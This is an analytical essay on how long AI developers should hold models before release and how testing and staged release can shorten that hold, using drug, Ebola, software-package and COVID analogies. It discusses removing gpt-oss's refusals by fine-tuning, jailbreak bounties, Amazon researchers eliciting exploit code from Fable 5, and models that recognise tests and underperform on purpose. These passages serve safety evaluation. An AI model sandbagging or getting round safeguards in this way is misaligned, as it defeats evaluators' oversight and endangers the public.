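Drug regulators face a similar choice, since they can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. The usual standard limits the chance of approving an ineffective drug to 2.5%, whatever the disease. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) used American data on the burden of each disease to calculate which limit would do the least expected harm. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapy in the analysis, the best limit was 23.9% to 27.8%, so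 the usual standard was far too strict. For prostate cancer the best limit was 1.2% to 1.5%, so the usual standard was somewhat too lax.

An earlier version, *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015), explains that dying patients lose much more by missing a drug that works than by trying one that doesn't. It also notes that the conventional limits came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does much less harm. Regulators still rely on these limits. According to the blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach to trial design in the FDA's guidance is to calibrate a trial to its rate of wrongly approving ineffective drugs.

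A single hold length for all AI models will usually be too long for some and too short for others. A large L is a reason to hold a model longer, as with one that could help a novice with a pathogen, while a large c is a reason to release it sooner, as with one that doctors urgently need. A model may have both, in which case only the ratio of L to c helps in choosing the length.

Montazerhodjat and Lo also suggest working backwards from an existing standard to the losses that would justify it. In the invented example, a 30-day hold is the best choice if L is worth about 390 days of delay, a 90-day hold if it is worth about 1,430 days, and a 270-day hold if it is worth about 89,000 days, or more than 240 years. A developer that has already chosen 30 days can ask whether it believes that finding a weapons capability early is worth only 390 days of delay.

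*Quantifying the Risk and Cost of Active Monitoring for Infectious Diseases* applied the cost balance to actual spending, using records from New York City, where people who might have been exposed to Ebola reported their health to officials every day. Monitoring cost $10 to $20 per person per day, and ruling out Ebola in someone who fell ill cost $10,000 to $30,000 at one hospital. A missed case could infect up to four more people. The cheapest monitoring period was 21 days for people with a 1 in 10,000 chance of developing Ebola and 31 days for those with a 1 in 1,000 chance.

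So the official 21 days was about right for the low-risk group and ten days too short for the higher-risk group. A tenfold rise in risk added only ten days, while a tenfold rise in stakes added about 100 in the AI example, because Ebola's late cases become rare much sooner. The results were also fairly stable, since doubling the top estimate of the daily cost, or halving the number of people a missed case would infect, shortened the best length by two or three days.

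### Losses too large to price

New York knew from invoices that its single Ebola case cost the city $4.3 million. Nobody has a comparable figure for an AI model that helps someone start a pandemic. The loss might be millions of lives or more, and estimates of its probability could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If L has no limit, the formula gives a hold that never ends. Delay might be catastrophic too, for example if it lets a careless rival take the lead. The developer would then be dividing one guess at an unlimited loss by another, and a critic could reasonably call the resulting number of days meaningless.

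One reply is to use a ceiling, which doesn't require setting a price. Gan does something close to this by reporting the risk of catastrophe and the loss to customers without converting one into the other, so readers can judge the trade-off themselves. Under one of Gan's policies, the risk falls from 75% to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

Setting a ceiling on residual risk makes the judgement about L easier to state, but it still requires that judgement, even from someone who never mentions L. In the invented example, stopping at a residual risk of 1% is the best choice only if L is worth about 4,300 days of delay, and stopping at 0.1% only if L is worth about 43,000.

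Another reply is to use a range for L and see how much the answer changes. The study of Ebola monitoring did this by choosing the length for which the highest plausible cost was lowest. In the AI example, a developer that assumes L is worth 1,000 days when it is really worth 10,000 releases the model too early and loses the equivalent of about 245 days of delay on average, whereas one that assumes 10,000 when L is really worth 1,000 waits too long and loses about 50. A developer that can't choose between the two values should therefore lean towards the longer hold.

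This sensitivity table gives the best length of hold, in days, when one assumption changes at a time. It shows which of the unknowns matters most.

| L, in days of delay | Original example | Lognormal curve | 5% starting probability | Median discovery time of 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17 | 21 | None | None |
| 1,000 | 74 | 64 | 7 | 31 |
| 10,000 | 175 | 214 | 108 | 459 |
| 100,000 | 275 | 510 | 208 | 861 |

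The lognormal figures ignore the first few days, when the hazard rate is still rising.

The critic is right that the table doesn't support a single hold. For an L of 10,000 days, the holds range from 108 to 459 days, and nobody has the data to say which column is closest to the truth. But the table does show that the curve can matter as much as L. On the original assumptions, raising L from 1,000 to 100,000 days changes the hold by about 200 days. With L fixed at 100,000 days, changing only the curve changes the hold by 235 days. People who disagree about the value of a catastrophe may therefore do better to find out how quickly testers find dangerous capabilities.

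A two-week hold is also hard to defend as a search for catastrophic capabilities, since every hold in the table's two bottom rows is at least 108 days. Someone justifying 14 days would have to argue that a dangerous capability is very unlikely, that testers would find it within days, or that the developer could withdraw the model before it caused much harm.

For the largest losses, the calculation can set a minimum length for the hold but can't justify release. Once the available tests have found every dangerous capability they can, more days of the same testing prevent no further loss, however large L is. The developer should therefore use the calculation to decide how long to keep testing, and a ceiling on risk to decide whether to release the model. If the risk is still above the ceiling when more testing stops helping, the developer should find better tests, strengthen the safeguards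 or withhold the model.

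## Using tests to shorten the hold

People learn about a model during a hold only by examining it, so a developer that searches harder or uses better methods can reach the same residual risk in fewer days. The number of days saved depends on how likely the tests are to reveal a dangerous capability if the model has one.

### Waiting a week for new software

Programmers build most software partly from packages, which are pieces of code that other people share in public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). Automated tools often install a new version of a package soon after it appears. Attackers exploit this by stealing a maintainer's login and publishing a malicious version. Many projects now use a cooldown, waiting until a version has been public for some days before installing it, so that others have time to spot any malicious code.

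*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) covers popular projects that use the cooldown setting in Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating dependencies. Of the general delays these projects set, 64.3% were seven days.

Seven days looks long compared with the recorded detection times. In September 2025 an attacker published malicious versions of chalk, debug and around a dozen other packages that people download more than 2 billion times a week. The malicious versions stayed up for roughly two hours, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. Jurković (2026), in *Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old*, timed five attacks from 2026 and found that the malicious versions lasted between 42 minutes and 4 hours 35 minutes. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *package managers need to cool down* that William Woodruff,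 an early advocate of cooldowns, examined ten attacks from 2024 and 2025, and that the attacker had less than a week in eight of them. GitHub set Dependabot's default cooldown to three days based on a review of 21 incidents.

These lists contain only attacks that somebody noticed, and mostly famous ones, so they probably undercount attacks that took a long time to discover. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package for stealing cloud login details that was downloaded 37,100 times before anyone discovered it. It was on PyPI from March 2021 to November 2024, so no practical cooldown would have stopped it.

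Accidental security flaws take far longer to discover than most malicious code. *Original Sin of npm* (2026) found a median of about 71 months between the first release of a flawed version and the publication of the flaw. Part of the reason for the difference is probably that security companies compete to scan new releases for malicious code. Malicious code is also easier to notice because it has to do something, such as send passwords to a stranger. A dangerous capability in an AI model is more like an accidental flaw, because nobody put it there deliberately and it has no effect until someone uses it. Detection times for hijacked packages are therefore a poor guide to how long a hold should be, but they show how quickly people can find a danger they understand when they search for it.

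### If everyone waits

Paterson (2026) objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that a cooldown works only because other people install the new version and get hacked. He calls them "unpaid, inadvertent beta testers". If everyone waited seven days, an attack that only its victims could reveal would go unnoticed for seven days and then hit everyone at once.

Woodruff answers, in Brockmeier's *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (2026), that the people who wait rely mainly on security companies with a financial incentive to find malware quickly. He also expects that some people will always install new versions immediately. The 2026 attacks partly support him. In one, a security company raised the alarm 26 minutes after the first malicious release, but in another the package's own community raised it, according to Jurković. Automatic scanning can also find a lot of malware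 before anyone falls victim to it. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a scanner that checked 91,949 PyPI packages over 37 days and found an average of 2.48 malicious ones a day, with only about two false alarms a day.

Paterson prefers an upload queue, in which the registry itself withholds each release from the public for a few days while scanners and volunteers examine it. Debian, a free operating system, makes packages wait at least 2 to 10 days before they enter its testing version.

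A hold on an AI model works like an upload queue, because everyone outside the developer's chosen group waits. This removes the unfairness that Paterson complains of, but it also removes the early users who would have revealed problems by running into them. A developer that wants a short hold needs a substitute for the security companies, which in practice means outside testers who have the model from the first day and are rewarded for being quick, such as with payment per finding.

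### How one test saved a week of quarantine

Public health has better evidence on how much waiting a test can replace. The CDC let people leave COVID-19 quarantine after day 7 with a negative test, and several groups modelled such rules. *Optimal COVID-19 quarantine and testing strategies* (Wells, Townsend and colleagues, 2021) calculated the probability that an infected person who still had no symptoms would infect someone after release. Seven days with a PCR test at the end were at least as safe as 14 days without a test. People tested on arrival instead had to stay 13 days for the same level of safety.

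So the same test saved seven days or one day, depending on when people took it. Soon after infection there is too little virus to detect. For quarantines longer than a week, the best time to test was day five or six, because the test becomes less sensitive again late in an infection.

An oil company followed the researchers' advice and tested workers bound for offshore rigs on arrival in quarantine and again 96 hours later. It found 47 infections, 16 of them in workers who had tested negative on arrival. Wells and colleagues estimate that without the second test, those 16 workers would have passed the virus on about nine times offshore.

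*Quarantine and testing strategies in contact tracing for SARS-CoV-2* (Quilty, Clifford and colleagues, 2021) compares PCR with rapid antigen tests. In its model, a PCR test detects every infection above a low level of virus. The rapid test detects 95% of infections when there is a lot of virus but only 30% when there is little. The table gives the share of onward transmission that each quarantine rule prevents. If a rule includes a test, it is taken on the last day of quarantine.

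| Days after exposure | No test | Rapid test | PCR test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 43% | 49% | 50% |
| 10 | 46% | 48% | 48% |
| 14 | 48% | 48% | 48% |

A test on day 7 makes up for ending quarantine a week early, while a test on day 14 adds nothing. The less sensitive test does almost as well as the better one. Seven days with a test comes out slightly ahead of 14 days under the quarantine model's assumptions that half of contacts comply with quarantine and two-thirds isolate after a positive test. But the range for seven days with PCR is wide, from 23% to 80%, so a gap of one or two points means little. These are the corrected figures; *Correction to Lancet Public Health 2021; 6* (2021) explains that a coding error had made testing look less effective than it was. Using a different model, Ashcroft and colleagues similarly found that cutting quarantine from ten days to seven added almost no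 risk if people took a PCR test on day five.

Early testing is more useful for a held model than for a virus, because the model's weights do not change over time the way an infection does. But after some weeks, testers know the model better and have better harnesses and newer published methods. A benchmark score from the first day can therefore miss a capability, much as a test on arrival can miss an infection. If a developer can afford only one expensive test, such as a study with novices, it should usually run the test late in the hold, with the best setup available by then, but early enough to act on the result.

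### Adding tests to the residual-risk formula

The sensitivity of a test, s, is the chance that it reveals a dangerous capability that is there. A clean result leaves a share 1 − s of the hidden capabilities undiscovered. After t quiet days and a clean final test,

residual risk = pS(t)(1 − s) / (1 − p + pS(t)(1 − s))

where p is again the starting probability and S(t) the share of capabilities still hidden on day t. In the invented example, with a 20% starting probability and an exponential curve with a median of 30 days, reaching a 1% ceiling took 139 days. A final test that catches half of the remaining capabilities cuts this to 109 days. One that catches 90% cuts it to 39.

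These savings are optimistic. Capabilities still hidden after 39 days of competent work are likely to be hard to find, so a test that catches 90% of all capabilities will probably catch a smaller share of them. Nobody knows how sensitive current AI tests are, either. Wells and colleagues could take the sensitivity of PCR from tests on people known to be infected. A developer could try something similar by training a model to hide a harmless skill and counting how often testers find it, although a deliberately hidden skill may not be typical of hidden capabilities.

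Repeating a test helps much less if every run misses the same dangerous capabilities than if the misses are independent. Suppose each run catches half of all dangerous capabilities. If the misses are independent, each new run halves the share still undetected. Now suppose that 40% of dangerous capabilities need a tool that the test harness lacks, and that each run catches five-sixths of the rest. A single run still catches half, but no number of runs can reveal the 40%.

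| Clean runs | Residual risk, independent misses | Residual risk, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 5.9% | 9.4% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 9.1% |

Because the runs share a blind spot, they provide no more evidence than about 1.3 independent runs would, however many are done. A single run with a different harness that catches half the capabilities in the blind spot would reduce the risk from 9.1% to 4.8%. Money for a sixth run is therefore better spent on a different kind of test.

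The same problem appears in the other two fields. Wells and colleagues did not model longer series of tests, partly because false negatives in the same person may be highly correlated. Datadog, which makes software monitoring tools, explains that package scanners such as its own GuardDog work only when someone has written a rule for the signs that an attacker leaves. Without that rule, repeating the scan gives the same clean result.

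### Counting effort instead of days

A developer could set part of the hold in hours of testing rather than calendar days, because hours are a better measure of how much searching has been done. Ten testers can do 400 hours in a week, while two need five weeks. A developer could also wait out a five-week hold without testing anything, which is harder if the hold requires 400 hours of skilled testing.

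Software engineers have long measured testing in this way. In 1979 Amrit Goel and Kazu Okumoto published a model of how testers find faults in a program. By the time testers have put in an amount of effort t, the expected number of faults they have found is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

Here a is the expected total number of faults, and b is the rate at which testers find each one. The actual total varies randomly around a. After testing effort t, the expected number still hidden is ae^(−bt), so with each equal block of effort testers find, on average, the same fraction of the remaining faults.

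If testers find no dangerous capability in a held model, they have nothing to plot. They can instead count lesser findings, such as a prompt that gets past the model's refusals or a change to the harness that raises a score by at least five points. They should define what counts before they start. In an invented example, testers find 40% of the remaining findings in each 100 hours of work.

| Hours of testing | New findings | Total so far | Expected still hidden |
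|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 200 | 24 | 64 | 36 |
| 300 | 14 | 78 | 22 |
| 400 | 9 | 87 | 13 |

The release rule built on this model compares the cost of more testing with what it saves. Let v be the saving from making a finding before release instead of after, and c the cost of one unit of effort. Testing pays as long as the expected rate of findings, abe^(−bt), multiplied by v is greater than c. Testers should therefore stop at

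T = (1/b) ln(abv/c)

If 100 hours of testing cost five times what an early finding saves, testers should stop after about 455 hours, with about ten findings still to be made. Dalal and Mallows's rule also compares the cost of testing with the savings from early findings, but it treats the total number of faults as unknown, so testers estimate it from their results. If they expected to have found 80% of the faults by now and have found 40, about ten remain. A program with more faults than expected therefore gets more testing.

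A flattening curve supports release only if the testers have kept varying their methods. If they have repeated one method, the curve shows only that this method has little left to find, which is the shared blind spot problem. Suppose the testers in the example get a better harness after 400 hours, and the next 100 hours produce 30 findings instead of the expected five. The estimate that 13 were still hidden was then far too low, and the developer should start a new curve.

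A useful check before release is to bring in a new team with its own tools. If its first 100 hours add only about five findings, the flat curve is much more convincing. Extrapolating from lesser findings to dangerous capabilities still requires judgement. A team that has stopped finding anything new is less likely to find something dangerous next week, but a rare, serious capability may not follow the same pattern as common, trivial ones.

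### Searching as hard as an attacker would

Testers can give a model more computing power for each task, better tools, help from experts, or further training. The gains vary widely. A higher token limit let one recent model complete cyber tasks about six times as long as those it completed under a lower limit, while picking the best of many attempts raised the hacking scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss by at most four points. OpenAI also had gpt-oss answer biology questions many times and took the majority answer, but this did not improve its results.

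Expert teams help testers choose realistic tasks and notice when a model is close to succeeding. But experts can also mislead testers, because a model's best approach may differ from a human's. Redwood Research points out that AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did. A model trained to imitate those experts might do worse than one that finds its own approach through trial and error, with a reward for success.

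OpenAI used this kind of training in 2025 to find out how dangerous its open-weight model gpt-oss could become. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser. Some of these problems were laboratory protocols in which another OpenAI model, o3, had planted errors, because gpt-oss trailed human experts most at spotting such errors.

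The trained model beat the experts on a test of long written answers, where it had previously refused most questions, but it still did worse than them at debugging protocols. It scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and below o3 on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside group, the two models scored about the same. According to OpenAI, its internal safety advisory group concluded that the trained model had not reached the company's "High" capability level in biology or cybersecurity. METR (2025) reviewed the method from outside, but not the decision to publish the weights.

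Only some of these results form a flat curve. The biology training raised many scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. Majority voting in biology and the extra methods in cybersecurity added little. A developer has a better reason to end a hold early when extra methods add so little than when scores are still rising with every increase in the token limit, as they were on AISI's cyber tasks.

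OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss, so releasing gpt-oss would give attackers little they didn't already have. The researchers had not put the other models through the same training, which if anything made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. A developer whose model is well ahead of its rivals could not use this argument.

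### Why clean tests cannot set an upper bound

A test can prove that a model is capable of at least what it did in the test. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that no evaluation can prove a model is incapable of more, because there is no principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out everything it can do. The paper's example is GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which at first exploited only 5% of a set of memory flaws in a cybersecurity benchmark. With a new harness, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times.

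They also say that a failed attempt to draw out a capability is not, on its own, strong evidence that the capability is absent. Under the residual-risk formula, the strength of that evidence depends on the test's sensitivity. With a 20% starting probability, a clean test lowers the risk to 11% if it would catch half of dangerous capabilities, and to about 0.25% if it would catch 99%. The GPT-4 Turbo case suggests that testers can believe their test would catch 99% when it would catch fewer than half.

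Redwood Research is more hopeful about its narrower claim that a strong team of testers can stand in for a lone terrorist. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle for misuse by people, if the testers are better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. They think current evaluations fall well short of that standard. They also warn that testers lose much of their advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights.

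The two positions are compatible. Good testing can support a bound on what a particular kind of attacker could do with a model in the near future using existing methods, but not on what anyone will ever do with it, because no team can match the whole research community. Tests can therefore shorten a hold most when the model will stay on the developer's servers and the main worry is amateurs. They can shorten it least when the developer plans to publish the weights, since the testers would have to match everyone who might download the model, for as long as anyone keeps a copy.

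All these calculations also assume that the model performs as well as it can. A model may recognise a test and behave differently, or underperform on purpose. More runs then add little, because the same problem affects every run. Further training can help where there are examples of good performance to train on, but Barnett and Thiergart note that none exist for skills that humans lack. Redwood Research suggests looking for scores that fall below the trend set by earlier models, although many trends are too irregular for this to be reliable. A developer that sees signs of underperformance should treat the sensitivity of the affected tests as close to zero, and should not shorten the hold because those tests found no dangerous capabilities.

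## Releasing in stages and retesting afterwards

A staged release can replace the later part of a long hold, when further testing inside the company finds little new. Each stage adds users and new kinds of use, and the developer can still restrict access or end it. But real users, a few of them hostile, have the model while the developer is still looking for dangerous capabilities.

### What a quiet stage can rule out

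Suppose each use of the model has an independent chance r of causing a dangerous event. The chance that n uses cause no such event is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−rn) when r is small. This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if n uses cause no dangerous event, the developer can be 95% confident that r is below about 3/n.

Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 uses without an event. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10 million takes 30 million, or three days of traffic for a service that handles 10 million conversations a day. If one event occurs in n uses, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer needs about 470,000 uses to rule out a rate above 1 in 100,000.

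The rule covers only events that someone would notice. If monitoring catches one dangerous event in ten, the limit rises to 30/n, and establishing the same limit takes three million uses instead of 300,000. A developer can estimate the catch rate by having staff make dangerous requests through ordinary accounts and counting how many the monitors flag.

Use during the early stages also has to resemble use after the wider release. If one company sends 300,000 nearly identical accounting queries, the developer learns little about anything except accounting. Vetted partners have little wish to attack anyone, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence about what criminals will be able to do with the model.

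Even a low rate can mean many events once more people use the model. In this invented plan, each stage has ten times as many uses as the one before, and monitoring catches every event.

| Stage | Uses, all quiet | Upper limit on the rate | Events the next stage could still bring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 |
| Partners | 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 |
| Some paying customers | 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 a day, at 10 million uses a day |

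Thirty cases of a model writing a crude phishing tool may be tolerable, but a single case of real help with a pathogen is not. No practical number of uses without an incident would rule out a danger like that, so the developer has to watch for near misses, such as a user who gets halfway through a forbidden protocol before a filter blocks the rest. Because near misses are more common than disasters, a release stage of moderate size can measure how often they happen.

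### Designing the stages

The developer first has to decide who gets early access. Partners with relevant skills are a sensible first group because they can test the model hard and report clearly. But a developer may choose friendly partners, and partners may keep quiet about bad results for fear of losing access. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests that a neutral "staged release board" choose them, which would help with both problems and bring in a wider range of uses. At least one stage before general release should include unvetted people, because otherwise the first hostile users will get access at the same time as everyone else.

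Next, the developer should write down what counts as an event or a near miss, who reads the logs, and how quickly. If a stage ends before anyone has reviewed its last week of logs, the developer moves on without that week's evidence.

Each stage needs a minimum number of uses and a minimum number of days. People might use a popular model 300,000 times within an hour, but nobody would have finished a month-long project with it by then. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) found no standard time between stages and notes that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

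In October 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set minimums for both the follow-up time and the number of people vaccinated in COVID-19 vaccine trials. Before a company applied for emergency authorisation, the agency wanted its main trial to have followed participants for a median of at least two months after their final dose (Krause and Gruber, 2020, *Emergency Use Authorization of Covid Vaccines*). This was meant to catch adverse reactions that may appear weeks after vaccination, according to New Hampshire Public Radio (2020). The agency also wanted well over 3,000 vaccinated people in the trials (TechTarget, *FDA Issues Guidance for Emergency Use of COVID-19 Vaccines*).

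By the 3/n rule, seeing no cases of a reaction in 3,000 people rules out a rate above 1 in 1,000. A reaction that affects one person in 100,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing among 3,000 people, however long doctors watch them. And because two months was the median follow-up, about half of the participants could have been followed for less time. The FDA accepted these gaps during a pandemic that was killing people every day, when a longer wait would have meant more deaths.

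Finally, the developer should decide before launch which findings would lead it to postpone the next stage, which to narrow access, and which to switch the model off. If it waits until after launch, it will have to make these decisions while customers are complaining.

### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, on 14 February 2019 but declined to release the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the misuses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, and automated spam and abuse. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and was not sure it was right.

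GPT-2 came in four sizes, and OpenAI published the weights one size at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the dates.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Reasons OpenAI gave for the step |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Small enough to pose little risk while researchers experimented |
| May | 355 million | Much less risky than the full model, and many others could already build one like it |
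| August | 774 million | Minimal evidence of misuse, and discussions with partners and other researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | Only slightly more convincing than the previous size, with no strong evidence of misuse |

Between stages, four research groups studied what the models could do. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. It did so even though a group at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 further to produce propaganda.

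OpenAI also hoped the delay would give people time to prepare, but a reliable detector for the model's text was not ready when the nine months ended. In August, the company estimated that a useful detector would need to be right at least 99.9% of the time. The one it built recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time, which OpenAI judged too low for the detector to work alone.

OpenAI searched for misuse by reading public forums, including some with a history of disinformation. It found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were building anything, and this discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this method could miss states and skilled criminals. OpenAI knew of no serious events, but it could not apply the 3/n rule, because published weights leave no record of use from which to count n.

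By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. OpenAI still kept to its schedule, partly to give other developers a complete staged release to learn from. That was a fair reason for an experiment, but by the autumn the delay probably gave very little protection.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, each time with a larger model that anyone could download. People therefore learned about each size from a smaller one, which works only if abilities grow smoothly with size. OpenAI said that a partner's findings or malicious use could change its plan, but it could only have withheld the next size, because it could not recall models that people had already downloaded. Recent staged releases instead give one model to a growing audience.

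### Claude Mythos and Fable

Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview for a 24-hour alignment review before broad internal use, the first time it had arranged such a review, according to the model's *System Card* (2026). Early signs in training had suggested that the model was very capable, and the company worried that it might damage internal systems. Staff began using an early version on 24 February 2026.

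Testing then showed that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. On 7 April, Anthropic announced that it would not release the model generally. Instead, it let organisations that maintain important software use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* contrasts this response to a specific danger with the case of GPT-2, which OpenAI had held back out of general caution because it did not know what effect the model would have.

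Anthropic's safety policy did not require the restriction, and a rule covering only catastrophic risk would not have required it either. The company had concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, and it held the model back because of a separate judgement about cyberattacks.

Anthropic said it hoped to offer models of this level to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, but it set no date. Some thought the wait too long, including Lifland in *Beware delaying public deployment*. On 9 June the company released a successor model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to the existing partners.

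Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When one triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic made the classifiers overcautious so that it could release sooner, and expected them to trigger in under 5% of sessions. It planned to loosen them later. This adds a second kind of stage, in which the audience stays the same and the restrictions shrink. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September the company had cut interventions by 85% on medical and biological questions, and by roughly 60% on cybersecurity for some users.

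Before launch, outsiders in a bounty programme spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, and found none. If success were equally likely in every hour, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit at about one success per 330 hours. At that rate, 500 attackers of similar skill working ten hours each could find as many as 15. The bounty result was also only part of the evidence, because the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

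Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government intervened.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who had access afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Internal use of Mythos Preview began | Anthropic staff |
| 7 April | Project Glasswing | Selected partners |
| 9 June | Launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The public (Fable), partners (Mythos) |
| 12 June | Export controls on both | No customers |
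| 26 June | Government approved a partial return of Mythos 5 | Some US organisations |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returned | The public |

Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After the government learned of this, it barred foreign nationals from both models. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called it the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

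Anthropic argued that the technique had revealed nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tried could write the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the suspension, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) confirms.

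Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the problem minor. But comparing a suspicious result with what older models can do is the right test, and it is quick. If the company and the government had agreed on that test before launch, they might have settled the matter in days without a shutdown.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

In late June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the offices cited security concerns and that the US government had never previously asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

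OpenAI agreed but objected to making this the normal process, because it keeps the best tools from developers, defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) also gives the company's own reason for releasing in phases. In its tests, the model found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not build a complete working attack by itself. But OpenAI acknowledged that such tests can't cover every way people will use a model or combine it with other tools.

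The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, ran further tests during the preview. OpenAI then released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Accounts differ on whether the company needed permission. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a source says the administration approved the release, while a White House official says no approval was needed and companies alone make release decisions. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI also called its participation voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. Refusing would still have been risky, because a government order had just taken Fable offline.

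OpenAI wanted to learn from the preview whether its safeguards would stop misuse and whether honest users could still get their work done. Twenty approved companies can provide good evidence on the second question. If each made 5,000 requests a day, they would make 1.3 million in 13 days, enough to show with some precision how often the safeguards block legitimate work. Few, if any, of those requests would be real attacks, so evidence about attackers had to come from simulated attacks. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for universal jailbreaks, and it hired outside experts whose work continued through the preview.

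### How often drugs turn out to be unsafe

Medicine has decades of records on dangers discovered only after release. Downing and colleagues (2017) studied all 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a drug's label) and official safety announcements up to February 2017. Within ten years of approval, 30.8% of the drugs had at least one such event, and the median time to the first was 4.2 years, as Fricker reports.

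These delays are long because trials are small and short. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to MDedge. A side effect that never appears in 1,000 patients could still affect 3,000 of every million people who take the drug. Trials would have to be longer to catch slow effects and larger to catch rare ones.

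Later safety actions were even more common among cancer drugs approved under a faster procedure, on earlier evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of 52 such drugs had at least one, the first after a median of 2.2 years. This doesn't show that fast approval doubles the risk, because the cancer study also counted routine additions to a drug's list of warnings, which Downing and colleagues left out.

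Regulators rarely responded by removing the drug. Of the 123 safety events in the study by Downing and colleagues, three were withdrawals, 61 were boxed warnings and 59 were announcements. Most late findings led doctors to use a drug more carefully. For an AI model, the equivalent is a stricter classifier or a narrower group of users, and a developer can impose either within days if it has prepared.

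Experience with medicines may overstate how well staged release would work for AI, though. A patient with a damaged liver goes to a doctor, who has no reason to hide it, while someone who gets a model to help with an attack tells nobody.

### When to retest

After release, a developer should retest the model on fixed dates, after a new elicitation technique appears, and after an incident. Fixed dates are the easiest to promise and check, but they delay the testing of new techniques. A developer that retests only every 90 days will try a new technique 45 days after publication on average, while attackers can try it the same day. When a published technique substantially raises scores on harmless tasks, the developer should therefore retest within days, starting with the tasks nearest to real danger.

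Some tests are worth repeating even if outside circumstances haven't changed. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran its slowest biology tests, which involved experts and trial participants, on an earlier version of the model because they took too long to run on the final one. It relied on automated scores to show that the two versions were similar. Late in its evaluations, the company also discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate what the model could do. A developer in this position should repeat the slow tests on the released version during the first stage, while few people have access.

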